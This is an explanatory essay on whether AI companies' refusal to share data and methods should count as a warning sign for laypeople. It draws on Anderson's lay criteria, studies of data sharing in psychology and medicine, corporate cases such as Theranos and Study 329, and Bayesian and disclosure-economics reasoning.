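# Withheld data and methods as a warning sign when AI evidence is proprietary

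## What is the test, and why is it hard to apply to AI companies?

Scientists expect one another to show the data behind a claim and to describe their methods in enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. When a scientist refuses, colleagues tend to grow suspicious, and so can people outside the field, because noticing a refusal takes no technical training. This warning sign is harder to interpret in AI because much of the evidence about what the most advanced systems can do, and how safely they do it, is proprietary, meaning that a company owns the data, methods or models and can lawfully keep them private. A company that withholds this evidence may be hiding something, or it may be protecting valuable property as companies ordinarily do.

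Withheld data and methods matter most as a warning sign to people who have little else to go on. Someone who cannot follow a climate model or audit a vaccine trial still has to decide what to believe about it, and mostly does so by deciding whom to trust. Philosophers call the signs this person can use second-order criteria (more plainly, "lay criteria") because they bear on the speaker and only indirectly on the claim.

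### Anderson's three assessments

One widely discussed set of criteria for laypeople judging scientific testimony comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She was answering an old complaint about democracy, that voters cannot follow the research on which good policy depends. She replied that they don't need to, provided they can tell which scientists are trustworthy and whether those scientists agree. She deliberately made the criteria easy enough for a person with a high-school education and a web browser to apply, using what turns up near the top of a simple search. Journalists still encounter the criteria. For example, a paper from the Reuters Institute (2026), a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford, has a section on using them to choose experts.

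For Anderson, judging whether someone is trustworthy means assessing their expertise, honesty and epistemic responsibility. Expertise depends on having access to the evidence as well as the skill to evaluate it. Anderson ranks it in eight steps, from laypeople up to the leaders of a field, and thinks anyone can place a scientist on this scale by looking up degrees, publications and prizes. An honest scientist doesn't lie, and doesn't mislead people by reporting only some of what she believes. Epistemic responsibility means answering to other inquirers for one's claims, by showing evidence and replying to objections.

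Honesty is not enough to pass the test, because an expert can sincerely believe something without having used her expertise to arrive at it. A layperson cannot watch her work in the laboratory, so Anderson looks for a visible sign that the scientist has used her skills responsibly, which is a willingness to be held to account. She describes two ways of failing. Dogmatists keep making a claim while ignoring counterevidence that competent people have raised, and so give no reason to think the claim rests on a rational weighing of evidence. The arrogant claim an authority they have no right to, by asking others to believe something on their say-so and refusing to account for it.

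Data sharing enters through a list of things a layperson can look for. Anderson calls one item "evasion of peer-review", and it has four parts:

- refusing to share data "for no good reason";
- refusing to reveal methods and procedures in enough detail for others to replicate the experiments;
- failing to submit research to peer-reviewed journals;
- publicizing ideas in the press or in political circles before making the case to experts.

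Another item is repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without answering the refutation. In Anderson's example, a denier of evolution insists that there are no transitional fossils. A paleontologist describes the series that links a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. Someone who knows nothing about whales can still see that the denier hasn't answered the paleontologist. A flat refusal to hand over data is supposed to be just as recognizable to a bystander who doesn't understand the data.

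Anderson treats this refusal to share data as evidence against a scientist's responsibility, not her honesty. Anderson's signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest (such as money from somebody with a stake in the claim), past fraud, misleading use of statistics, and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. A scientist who withholds her data prevents others from checking her work, but that by itself is not grounds for calling her a liar. It does make her honesty harder to assess, because cherry-picking is one of the signs of dishonesty and is very hard to detect in a dataset that nobody else has seen.

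### Can laypeople use it?

Anderson applied her criteria to climate change and found them easy to use. One of her cases is the "hockey-stick" controversy, which concerned a reconstruction of a thousand years of northern temperatures that showed a steep and unprecedented recent rise. Two critics attacked it in 2003. The next year, one of the original researchers published new work, based on better data, that showed the same pattern. The US National Academy of Sciences later investigated and found errors in the original reconstruction, but confirmed the substance of the result. Other scientists found the same warming by different methods. Opponents ignored these findings and kept alleging fraud. A reader with no knowledge of climatology could learn all of this from Wikipedia and see which side was answering the other's arguments.

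Critics think this was a favourable case. A high-school education does not obviously teach anyone to detect plagiarism, or to find out whether a researcher has refused a request for data, and a new emergency will not have a well-maintained encyclopedia article. In 2015, during the West African Ebola epidemic, Ghana's Food and Drugs Authority had approved trials of two vaccines. The Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences, a body of eminent scholars, publicly objected that one of the trials was unsafe. Both bodies could claim relevant expertise, and because they spoke as institutions, nobody could rank the individual scientists behind the statements. Most people heard of the dispute through radio and newspapers that increased their fear. Parliament suspended the trials and approved them five months later, but by then they had lost momentum, and they never took place.

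The critics who raise this objection would keep lay criteria but shift more of the work to experts. They say experts should tell the public about their qualifications, their track record and the state of scientific opinion in a form that people can use, and science journalists should check this information. The proposal's weakness, which its defenders concede, is that a dishonest expert would be supplying the material used to assess her.

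### Where AI strains the test

The public depends heavily on AI developers to learn how their models performed in safety tests. A developer may publish a system card, which describes its tests of a model, or a risk report, which assesses the risks of its models and practices. The company decides what goes into both. A model consists largely of weights, the numbers it learned in training. If a developer releases open weights, anyone can download them and run the model. With closed weights, the developer keeps them, and outsiders can only send queries and read the responses.

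Anderson had individual scientists in mind, but here the source is usually a company. In *How Can We Assess Whether to Trust Collectives of Scientists?*, the philosopher Elinor Clark examines how lay criteria apply to groups, and several apply poorly. Companies don't have PhDs, for example. A trustworthy lead scientist may work for an untrustworthy organization (Clark's example is a tobacco company's research team), and a spokesperson can report the group's findings accurately without believing them. It is also unclear which group to judge. In Clark's example of Google's DeepMind, it could be the corporation, the department, or the few people who did the research. She recommends judging both the individuals and the group, and adds questions about the group's structure, such as whether commercial interests have undue influence on it. That seems right, but it takes much more work than a web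 search.

It is also harder to tell who is responsible for a refusal when it comes from a company. The researcher who ran a test may be willing to show the results but have signed a nondisclosure agreement, a contract that forbids revealing specified information. Her silence then reflects her employer's policy, and it would be unfair to read it as arrogance.

Anderson's criterion of expertise requires both skill and access to the evidence. In climate science, thousands of people in separate institutions have both, but in AI the developers hold most of the access. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey of the field, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and universities produced one. A professor of machine learning may have the skill but lack the training data, the internal test results and the weights. The people who do have them are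 paid by the firm whose product is in question, a conflict of interest that Anderson lists under honesty. This conflict counts against the people with the best access even if nobody has refused to share anything, and experts without the conflict have usually seen less of the evidence.

This also weakens Anderson's fallback. When laypeople cannot choose between individual experts, she tells them to follow the consensus of trustworthy ones, and to suspend judgment until there is a consensus. She gives weight to agreement because it comes from diverse inquirers with access to different kinds of evidence. But most of the people in a position to agree on a claim about one closed model's internal tests are colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

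The test is also hard to apply because secrecy is so common among AI developers. If the four parts of "evasion of peer-review" are read literally, a developer that announces a model on its own website, with a system card and no journal article, fails at least two of them. If it also withholds its data and training details, it is at risk of failing the others. The Stanford survey found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code and made that code open source for only four. It warns that such opacity limits outsiders' ability to reproduce results and validate safety claims. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that the average transparency score of the developers it covers fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year. Governments are little better informed than the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad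 review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes policymakers' access to information about developers' testing and monitoring as limited.

Some developers do submit their work to expert scrutiny. The Chinese company DeepSeek put its R1 model through peer review, and the study made the cover of *Nature* in 2025. A critical review of the study's methods, ethical governance and scientific claims followed, and the reviewer explained the background in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*. This is roughly how Anderson supposes science to work, with experts able to see a claim and free to find fault with it. But most developers don't do this, so failing the test hardly sets a company apart. University scientists also refuse requests for data, sometimes innocently, but they are at least departing from their profession's stated expectations when they do.

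An AI company can hinder replication by withholding the object of study itself. The hockey-stick case has no close parallel, because that study's critics and successors could go back to the Earth's climate, which no research group owns. Outsiders can still learn something by querying a closed model, but Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* why this falls short of replication. The query goes to a whole product, which may include hidden instructions, filters and search tools besides the model, and the outsider cannot tell which component produced the behaviour. The product also changes. On one test of whether a model could recognize prime numbers, performance differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both GPT-3.5 versions have since gone out of service,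 so nobody can now repeat that part of the experiment, however fully the researchers described their methods.

### "For no good reason"

If withholding is routine, the test depends almost entirely on Anderson's qualification that the refusal must be "for no good reason". She does not explain the qualification. She says only that the item on peer review is "plain enough", and her examples concern other items. Read strictly, the qualification applies only to data, so a scientist who conceals her methods would have no excuse. Anderson seems unlikely to have meant this. She was writing about a public controversy in which the people avoiding peer review had no obvious excuse, and the question of what would count as a good one hardly came up.

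AI companies can cite competition, security and the danger of the information itself as reasons for withholding data and methods. Clark suggests that, beyond steps such as submitting to peer review, transparency may be of limited use as a sign when research is proprietary or potentially harmful to the public. But she does not weigh these two grounds against each other, and a reader may fairly doubt that protecting revenue by keeping a training method from competitors should excuse as much secrecy as protecting the public from a dangerous recipe.

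A deeper difficulty is that judging the reason can require the expertise that lay criteria were meant to do without. Suppose a company announces that its new model gives a novice no real help in making a biological weapon, and declines to publish the test questions because they would be hazardous in themselves. Judging that reason with any confidence requires knowing some biology and having seen the questions. A layperson has done neither, so she can tell that the company has refused, as Anderson promised, but not whether its reason is good.

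A company's refusal to share evidence raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a company that refuses is more likely to be careless, or to be hiding bad results, than one that shares. The second is how much support its claim has for someone who cannot examine the evidence. If a company withholds biological test questions because publishing them would be hazardous, and the hazard is real, the refusal doesn't reflect badly on the company. Outsiders are still no better able to check that the model is safe than if the company had given no reason. But if a company with a poor excuse for its secrecy says its model can factor a certain kind of large number, anyone who can send the model such a number can check the answer by multiplying the factors it returns, even if they distrust the company.

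## How often has a refusal to share hidden a problem?

Psychologists and medical researchers have studied whether people who refuse to share data are more likely to have produced flawed work. Their results suggest that refusal is a weaker warning sign than one might expect. Most researchers don't share data when a stranger asks, so a refusal cannot usually mean fraud, and the best-known evidence linking refusal to sloppier work has not replicated. Editors who obtain raw data often find serious problems, but many of these are in the work of people who agreed to share.

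### Most researchers don't share

In the summer of 2005, a group at the University of Amsterdam asked for the data behind 141 papers in four leading journals of the American Psychological Association (APA), to check whether a few extreme data points were driving the results. Every author contacted had signed a statement promising to share data for this kind of check. *Willingness to Share Research Data* (Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar, 2011) reports that 73% did not share. The group sent more than 400 e-mails over six months and never got to do the study it had planned. The APA's rule made an exception for data that someone has a legal right to keep proprietary, so it would have excused many company scientists from sharing.

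Many journals now ask authors to state in print whether they will share their data, but these statements have not helped much. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, examined 3,556 articles that 333 open-access journals published in January 2019. In 1,792 of them, the authors indicated they were willing to share. When the researchers asked for the data, 93% of these authors declined or did not reply, and only 122 (6.8%) supplied it.

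Data from medical trials seem no easier to get. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* describes an attempt to get the data from 130 trials, which succeeded for four. Danchev, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Data Sharing*, examined 487 trials in three of the most prestigious medical journals. In 334 cases, the researchers had declared that they would share data, but only two of the data sets were publicly available on a journal's website.

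The reasons for not sharing data are often mundane. For *Data is not available upon request*, Hussey (2025) asked for the data behind 52 articles that used the same psychological test. For 22 articles, authors replied that they were able and willing to share, but only 14 data sets arrived. Some of the people he wrote to had retired, left academia or gone on maternity leave. Others raised legal or ethical worries, stopped answering, or wanted to use a university platform that did not exist yet. Authors who had promised in print to share on request did so in 3 of 18 cases, compared with 8 of 31 for authors who had made no statement. With numbers this small, the difference could be chance, but "available upon request" was not a reliable sign that authors would share.

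Whether researchers share their data depends a great deal on who asks. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2025) reports that the journal *Anaesthesia* requested the anonymised patient records behind 68 trials it was considering for publication, and received them for 59 (87%). Bramley suggests that incentives could explain the difference, since these researchers still wanted something from the journal. Most researchers, it seems, can find their data when publication depends on it. An unanswered e-mail from a stranger is therefore weak evidence of a problem, while a refusal to an editor who is deciding whether to publish the paper is rarer and harder to explain.

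### Do the people who refuse make more mistakes?

Testing whether withheld data are worse than shared data is difficult because nobody can check data they don't have. Wicherts and colleagues instead looked for mistakes visible in the published papers. Psychologists usually report a test statistic, the degrees of freedom (which depend on the size and design of the study) and a p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. By convention, a p-value below .05 counts as statistically significant. The test statistic and degrees of freedom determine the p-value, apart from a choice about what kind of test to use, so anyone can recalculate it and check the reported value.

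The researchers recalculated 1,148 results in 49 of the papers. Authors had shared some data for 21 of these papers. The other 28 contained about half of the results but 36 of the 49 reporting errors. Seven papers presented at least one result as significant when recalculation showed it wasn't, and all seven were among the 28 without shared data. The evidence in those 28 papers was also weaker, with 17% of their significant p-values falling between .03 and .05, close to the cut-off, compared with 9% in the papers with shared data.

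This is close to a direct test of Anderson's criterion, including her qualification that the refusal be "for no good reason". The researchers used only two journals, partly because no author there had declined to share data on grounds of ownership, ethics or an ongoing project. Even at face value, the result is modest. Of the 28 papers without shared data, 21 contained no false claim of significance, so anyone who assumed that a refusal hid one would have been wrong three times out of four.

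The link between withheld data and errors could also have a cause other than fear of exposure. Wicherts and colleagues point out that careful researchers may both keep their data in order and make fewer errors. The cause hardly matters to a layperson compared with whether the link is real, because a sign of carelessness would be useful too.

Nuijten, Borghuis and colleagues (2017) predicted, in *Journal Data Sharing Policies and Statistical Reporting Inconsistencies in Psychology*, that articles with publicly posted data would contain fewer errors. In 498 articles from two journals on decision-making, an average of 10.7% of results were inconsistent in articles with open data, compared with 8.8% in articles without. In 4,017 psychology articles from a second set of journals, the figures were 13.7% and 12.9%. Both differences were in the opposite direction to the prediction, but neither was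 statistically significant. A third study, of a journal that awards badges for open data, also found no link. The only result in favour of openness was that errors rose more slowly at the publisher PLOS, after it began to require open data, than at a journal with looser rules.

These results don't quite contradict the earlier ones, because posting data for anyone to download is different from giving it to someone who has said he intends to check your work. Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2023) ran a closer test in *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology*. They first repeated the 2011 analysis with the original data and code, which Wicherts sent them, and got the same answer. They then analysed a larger set of psychology papers, from 2012, whose authors had received requests for data. Among the 286 papers they could analyse, false claims of significance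 appeared in 14 of the 178 without shared data (8%) and 7 of the 108 with it (6%). Counting errors of every size, papers with shared data had 17% fewer, compared with 56% fewer in the original study, and the new difference could easily be chance. The team also tried 96 reasonable variations of the analysis, and only 7 produced a significant link between sharing and errors.

The two teams that failed to find the link both used statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values automatically. It misses results in tables or in unusual formats, whereas Wicherts and colleagues had searched by hand. When Claesen and colleagues used the program's results for the original 49 papers, the link disappeared there too. They concluded that the original effect depended on results in a few papers. A modest link may still exist, since their larger sample is compatible with anything from about 47% fewer errors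 among those who share to about 31% more. But this evidence is too weak to support confidence that a psychologist who ignores a request for data has made more mistakes than one who answers it.

### What editors found in the raw data

Misreported p-values reveal only some of the problems that withheld data might hide. Someone who invents a whole data set can calculate every statistic from it correctly, so only examining the data would expose the fraud. Two journal editors have insisted on seeing authors' data.

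*No raw data, no science* (Miyakawa, 2020) reports on 180 manuscripts that Miyakawa handled over nearly three years as editor-in-chief of *Molecular Brain*. In 41 cases, he asked for the raw data before sending the paper to reviewers. In 21 of those cases, the authors withdrew the manuscript. He rejected 19 of the remaining 20 because the data were inadequate. Some authors sent only part of the data, seven sent data that did not match the results in the manuscript, and in two cases he found signs of duplicated or improperly spliced images. Fourteen of the 40 withdrawn or rejected manuscripts later appeared in other journals. Twelve of the 14 were in journals that required or recommended sharing data on request. Miyakawa wrote to their authors, and none sent him complete data.

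Miyakawa suspects that in some of these cases the data never existed. He may well be right, but the numbers cannot show how often. An author can withdraw a paper because another journal will take it with less trouble, and Miyakawa's request also required some extra statistical work. He also polled researchers on Twitter, and about half of those from the life sciences guessed that more than two thirds of such manuscripts involved fabrication, but the poll measures how suspicious scientists are of one another, not how common fraud is. More importantly, he asked for raw data only when the results looked "too beautiful to be true", so his 41 manuscripts were the ones most likely to fail.

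In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020), John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor at the journal, assessed 526 trials submitted to it. He found false data in 67 (44%) of the 153 trials for which he had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient, and in 6 (2%) of the 373 for which he had only the manuscript and supporting documents. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its false data were bad enough that a journal would have to retract it. Zombies made up 26% of the trials with spreadsheets and 1% of those without.

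Carlisle at first requested spreadsheets only from authors whose trials had made him suspicious. In March 2019, the journal began requesting them routinely from the countries that submitted the most manuscripts. After this change, the share of spreadsheets in which he found false data fell only from 50% (8 of 16) to 43% (59 of 137). The later trials were still not a random sample, since most came from a few countries. Carlisle made the judgments himself, knew where each trial came from, and concedes that bias may have affected his results by country. He also counted some honest mistakes as "false" data, such as those in two trials that the journal published after working with the authors to correct them.

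The 2% figure does not mean that trials without spreadsheets were sounder. Carlisle could look for strange patterns among thousands of individual values in a spreadsheet, but a manuscript contained perhaps ten averages. He missed things even with spreadsheets. He did not notice repeated sequences of numbers in one group of trial data until the paper's fourth revision, and its authors then explained that an uncredited medical student had made the data up.

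Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 of the trials from the period of routine data requests and found 35 with problems that would have justified retraction. The journal had patient-level data for all 35. Little besides the data reliably distinguished these trials from the rest. Because the 209 trials largely overlap with Carlisle's, these findings do not independently confirm Carlisle's evidence.

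The people whose false data Carlisle found in those spreadsheets had all sent them in, so looking for refusals to share would not have caught them. Perhaps they did not expect anyone to read the spreadsheets closely, or did not know that anything was wrong. A layperson who trusted a trial because its authors had shared the data would often have been wrong. Sharing helped because an editor with the right skills then spent hours examining the data.

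A request for data can also bring errors to light before anyone reads the data. In Bramley's later study, six of the 68 trial teams reported errors in their own manuscripts after receiving the request, with no other prompting.

Opening the data doesn't always reveal a serious problem. *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges* reports an attempt to recalculate the results of 25 psychology articles from their posted data. In 16 of them, at least one number was initially off by more than 10%. After the original authors helped, 37 of the 789 values still didn't match, but this did not appear to affect the articles' conclusions. The discrepancies mostly came from unclear descriptions of the analysis. These authors had volunteered their data, so the results can't show what researchers who refuse to share might be hiding.

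### A refusal with sound science behind it

The Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia maintains one of the main records of land temperatures. For years its scientists turned down requests for the weather-station readings behind it, partly because some national weather services had supplied theirs on condition that the unit not pass them on. In November 2009, somebody hacked the university and published more than a thousand of the unit's e-mails. In one, the director, Phil Jones, asked a colleague to delete correspondence about a report by the UN's climate panel. By Anderson's criteria this looks very bad, because the unit had refused to share data and its director did not seem to want to answer to his critics.

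In 2010, a parliamentary committee and two panels set up by the university reviewed the affair. The most detailed review, led by the former civil servant Muir Russell, criticized the unit for its lack of openness and called one of its older graphs misleading, but found no reason to doubt the scientists' rigour and honesty. To check whether the withheld data had mattered, Russell's team downloaded station readings from public sources, wrote their own program in a couple of days, and produced a temperature curve much like the unit's. The following year, the unit published nearly all of the station records, after Britain's information regulator had ordered the university to release data to a physicist who had requested them. A separate project led by Richard Muller, a physicist who had criticized the field, found about the same warming.

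The refusals were a fair sign that the unit fell short on epistemic responsibility, but a poor guide to whether its results were right. Checking those results was much easier because most of the readings were available elsewhere. If the unit had held the only copy, the panels could still have vouched for the scientists' conduct, but they could not have reproduced the temperature record from public data in a few days.

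### When companies' evidence came out

Companies seldom have to refuse to share their evidence, because it is secret by default and few people can demand it. In one of the starkest cases, academics used patient records belonging to a company called Surgisphere in two prominent 2020 papers on Covid-19. As Carlisle recounts, the journals retracted both papers within an hour of each other because all but one of the authors had no access to the "confidential" records. The authors wrote that they could "no longer vouch" for the data, which Carlisle calls illogical, presumably because people who had never seen the records could never have vouched for them. Outsiders never got to check whether the records were genuine.

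Governments stockpiled the influenza drug Tamiflu at great expense, partly because an analysis funded by its maker, Roche, had pooled ten trials and reported fewer complications and hospital admissions. Most of those trials were unpublished. In 2009, reviewers from Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, began asking for the full trial reports. Getting them took about four years and a public campaign by the *British Medical Journal*. In 2014, the reviewers, led by Tom Jefferson, concluded that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day and made nausea and vomiting more common. They found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. A year later, another group, whose funding came indirectly from Roche, analysed patient-level data from the company's trials and concluded that the drug did reduce hospital admissions among people who really had influenza.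 The dispute continued, but both sides could now cite the trials.

**Study 329** tested the antidepressant paroxetine in 275 depressed adolescents. An article published in 2001 called the drug effective and generally well tolerated. New York's attorney general sued the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, in 2004, and the settlement led the company to publish reports of its trials. In 2015, Joanna Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed Study 329 using both the company's reports and the patients' records. They found that paroxetine had worked no better than a placebo and that suicidal thoughts or behaviour had been more common among the adolescents taking it. The company knew by 1998 that the trial had failed to show a benefit. An internal company document from that year advised against admitting this because it would hurt the drug commercially.

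The American start-up Theranos claimed that it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger, but it published almost nothing about how, citing trade secrets. In February 2015, the medical researcher John Ioannidis complained that outsiders could not assess a technology that was missing from the scientific literature. That October, the *Wall Street Journal*, drawing on former employees, reported that the company ran most of its tests on ordinary machines made by other firms. Theranos later threw out two years of results from its own device, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors. The lay criterion worked well here, since Ioannidis could raise the alarm months before the *Journal* did and without inside knowledge, although the same complaint would have applied to plenty of honest start-ups.

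Epic sells hospital software in the United States, and hundreds of hospitals were using its proprietary model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model assigned the first a higher risk 63% of the time, whereas Epic had reported 76% to 83% in its own documents. At the alert setting the hospital used, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Epic disputed the study, arguing among other things that hospitals need to tune the model to their own patients. The Michigan team could test the model without Epic's data or code because the hospital had the model's predictions and knew which patients had developed sepsis.

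**AlphaChip.** In 2021, researchers at Google reported in *Nature* that an AI system could arrange the large components of a computer chip in under six hours, at least as well as human engineers could. Some of the key evidence came from Google's own chip designs, which it kept private. Google released code the next year, but not everything needed to repeat the original experiments. A group at the University of California, San Diego, led by Andrew Kahng, reconstructed the missing parts as best it could. In 2023 it reported that older methods and commercial tools generally did better on the designs it could test. The Google team objected that Kahng's group had skipped the system's preliminary training, on which the method depends, and had used far too little computing power.

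*Nature* put a warning on the paper in 2023 and investigated. In 2024 it removed the warning and published an addendum from the authors. That year Google also released a pre-trained version of the system and said it had used the method in several generations of its own chips. Critics were not persuaded. The Google team pointed out that one of them, Igor Markov, worked for a company that sells rival design tools. At the end of 2024 the paper had not been retracted and the two sides still disagreed. Nobody had shown that Google was hiding a failure, but outsiders still could not rerun the original comparison on the private designs.

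### Why these cases don't give a base rate

Lawyers, reporters and reviewers go after company records that already look wrong, often because an insider has talked. Miyakawa, similarly, asked for raw data only when the results looked too good. Because cases like Study 329 and Theranos came to light this way, they don't show that companies usually keep their evidence secret because it is bad.

As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 companies withhold evidence and 50 of them are hiding something serious. Outsiders open the records of 20 that they have strong reasons to suspect, and 15 turn out to be hiding something. The opened cases would suggest a rate of 75%, when the true rate is 5%. Publicity makes this worse, because a company whose secret files prove to be in order rarely makes the news. In practice, the rate could just as well be higher than anybody thinks, because many bad cases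 may never come out. As with Carlisle's trials without spreadsheets, a record can look clean when nobody is able to examine it.

To measure how often withheld data hides a problem, someone has to examine a whole set of records, not just the suspicious ones. Regulators sometimes make this possible. Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration and submit the results, including those they never publish. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues used the agency's files to trace 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The agency had judged 38 of the trials positive, and the companies had published 37 of those. Of the 36 it had judged negative or doubtful, 22 were never published in a journal, 11 were published in a way that made the result look positive, and 3 were published in a way that matched the agency's judgment.

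Of the 23 unpublished trials of these drugs, 22 had disappointing results. That is a much stronger link than anyone has found between psychologists' failure to answer e-mails requesting data and errors in their papers. The drug companies chose which results to publish after seeing them, whereas a professor may not share data because they were too busy to write a codebook. The trials covered only antidepressants, so the figure may not apply to other industries. No one has been able to make a similar count for AI developers, because there is no public register of all the tests they run.

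## What can be inferred from silence?

A refusal to share evidence is a warning sign only if people whose work is unsound refuse more often than people whose work is sound. Statisticians measure the strength of such a sign with a likelihood ratio, which here is the probability of a refusal if the work is unsound divided by the probability of a refusal if it is sound. If people with unsound work are twice as likely to refuse, the likelihood ratio is 2.

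### Weighing a refusal

Bayes' rule tells a reader how far to revise a belief when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, where 1 to 1 means a 50% chance and 3 to 1 means 75%:

$$\text{odds after the refusal} = \text{odds before the refusal} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

In one invented example, 40% of authors in an academic field who have sound results refuse to share their data, as do 80% of those with unsound results. In another, 95% of companies in an industry that have sound evidence withhold it, as do 99% of those with unsound evidence. A reader who starts at even odds in both cases should, after a refusal, put the probability that the work is unsound at about 67% in the academic field and 51% in the industry.

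| Invented case | Likelihood ratio of a refusal | Chance the work is unsound after a refusal | Chance the work is unsound after sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic field (40% and 80% refuse) | 2 | 67% | 25% |
| Industry (95% and 99% withhold) | 1.04 | 51% | 17% |

Suppose an academic field has 100 sound and 100 unsound authors, and 40 of the sound ones and 80 of the unsound ones refuse to share their data or methods. Then 80 of the 120 who refuse are unsound. In the industry, 99 of the 194 companies that withhold theirs are unsound, barely more than half.

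The industry is close to pooling, in which parties with good evidence behave like those with bad evidence, so their behaviour does not distinguish them. In the limiting case, that behaviour is what *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) calls a "neutral" signal, one that is equally likely whatever the truth is and so leaves every belief unchanged.

The last column of the table shows that sharing is stronger evidence of soundness in the secretive industry than in the academic field, because a sound company there is five times as likely to share as an unsound one. But only six of the 200 companies share, so readers seldom get that evidence. Anyone who would be reassured by seeing a company's evidence must also be at least slightly worried by not seeing it, but when nearly every company withholds, silence can lower the estimated chance that a company is sound by just one percentage point.

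The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. If a reader starts out thinking that one author in ten is unsound, a refusal in the academic field should raise her estimate to about 18%. That is nearly double, but she should still think the work is probably fine.

Real likelihood ratios can be just as modest. If "unsound" means containing a false claim of statistical significance, the ratio is 2 for the psychology papers that Wicherts and colleagues checked and about 1.1 in the larger follow-up by Claesen and colleagues.

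### The unravelling argument

Some economists have argued that silence should be much more damning than this. They reason from what a seller with good news would do, rather than from statistics about past refusals.

Suppose five sellers have goods of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each seller knows the quality of his own goods and can prove it for free. Buyers know the range but not who has what, and they pay what they expect the goods to be worth. If every seller stays silent, buyers pay 3, the average. The sellers with 4 and 5 can do better, so they prove their quality. Buyers now know that the silent sellers' goods average only 2, so the seller with 3 proves his quality too. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the seller with 2 does the same. Only the worst seller is still silent, and buyers can infer from his silence that his goods are of quality 1. Economists call this unravelling.

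Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that full disclosure doesn't require competition between sellers. His example is a monopolist who sells closed boxes, each holding between 0 and 100 apples. The seller can't lie, but he can be vague or say nothing. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the box is empty. Buyers therefore assume the worst consistent with what the seller has said, and the seller, who knows this, tells them everything.

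The buyers in this story have never dealt with the seller before and never will again, so the argument is attractive for judging a company with a new kind of product and no track record. If it held for AI companies, a layperson could treat every unexplained gap in a safety report as bad news.

Milgrom reached the same conclusion for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about his product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. Full disclosure follows if the buyer can tell when something is missing, which Milgrom recognized as a strong assumption. In effect, she must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

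He also considered a buyer who has time to see only a few of the items. The salesman shows her the most favourable ones, and she assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one she saw. If a company has run ten tests and shows her scores of 95, 93 and 90, she concludes that the other seven scores were 90 or lower. The selection hasn't fooled her, but she can't tell whether the lowest score was 88 or 12.

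### When silence doesn't mean the worst

Many respectable companies keep quiet about many things, so at least one of the argument's assumptions must often be false. It assumes that disclosure has few drawbacks for the company, that the audience knows the evidence exists, that outsiders can verify what the company discloses, and that the audience is suspicious enough of silence.

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia included a cost of disclosure in his model. A company might have to pay for an audit, or the information might help its rivals. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* presents a simplified version in which a company discloses only if doing so raises investors' valuation of it by more than the cost. Companies above a threshold value therefore disclose, and those below it stay silent. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so its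 value minus the cost must equal the average value of the silent companies.

Suppose the companies' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If disclosure costs 10, the threshold is 20, since 20 minus 10 is the average of the values from 0 to 20. If it costs 30, the threshold rises to 60, and the silent companies average 30. At a cost of 50 or more, no company discloses, and an outsider can only assume that a silent company is average for the industry. A moderate cost is therefore enough to keep many decent companies silent.

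The precision of the withheld evidence also matters. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) describes a later result of Verrecchia's in which the threshold for disclosure falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information does a company more damage. By that result, silence about an exact measurement is a worse sign than silence about a rough impression.

Smith adds that good news does not always help competitors. A company that has found a cheaper way to make its product may want rivals to know, since they may respond by producing less. It then has two reasons to disclose, to impress investors and to discourage rivals, and unravelling returns. But announcing that demand for everybody's product is rising invites competition. "Competitively sensitive" is therefore a better excuse for withholding news of rising demand than news of lower costs.

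Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their company's later earnings. One answer is that outsiders may not know whether the manager has the information. Some companies are silent because they never ran the test, but they cannot easily prove that, so outsiders have trouble distinguishing them from companies that are withholding bad results.

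Suppose the spread of values is the same and half the companies have run a test that reveals their value. Smith's formula then predicts that tested companies worth less than about 41 will stay silent. The silent group also averages about 41, not far below the industry average of 50, because most of its members haven't run the test. If 90% of companies have run it, the threshold drops to about 24. Silence looks worse when outsiders are surer that the evidence exists, which is a good reason to have public registers of tests, even without results.

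If sellers can lie without being caught, the one with the worst goods has no need to keep quiet, because he can claim to have the best. Grossman's example is a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, a statement too vague to check. When quality is too expensive to demonstrate, buyers treat all sellers alike, and good sellers can't stand out by claiming to be better.

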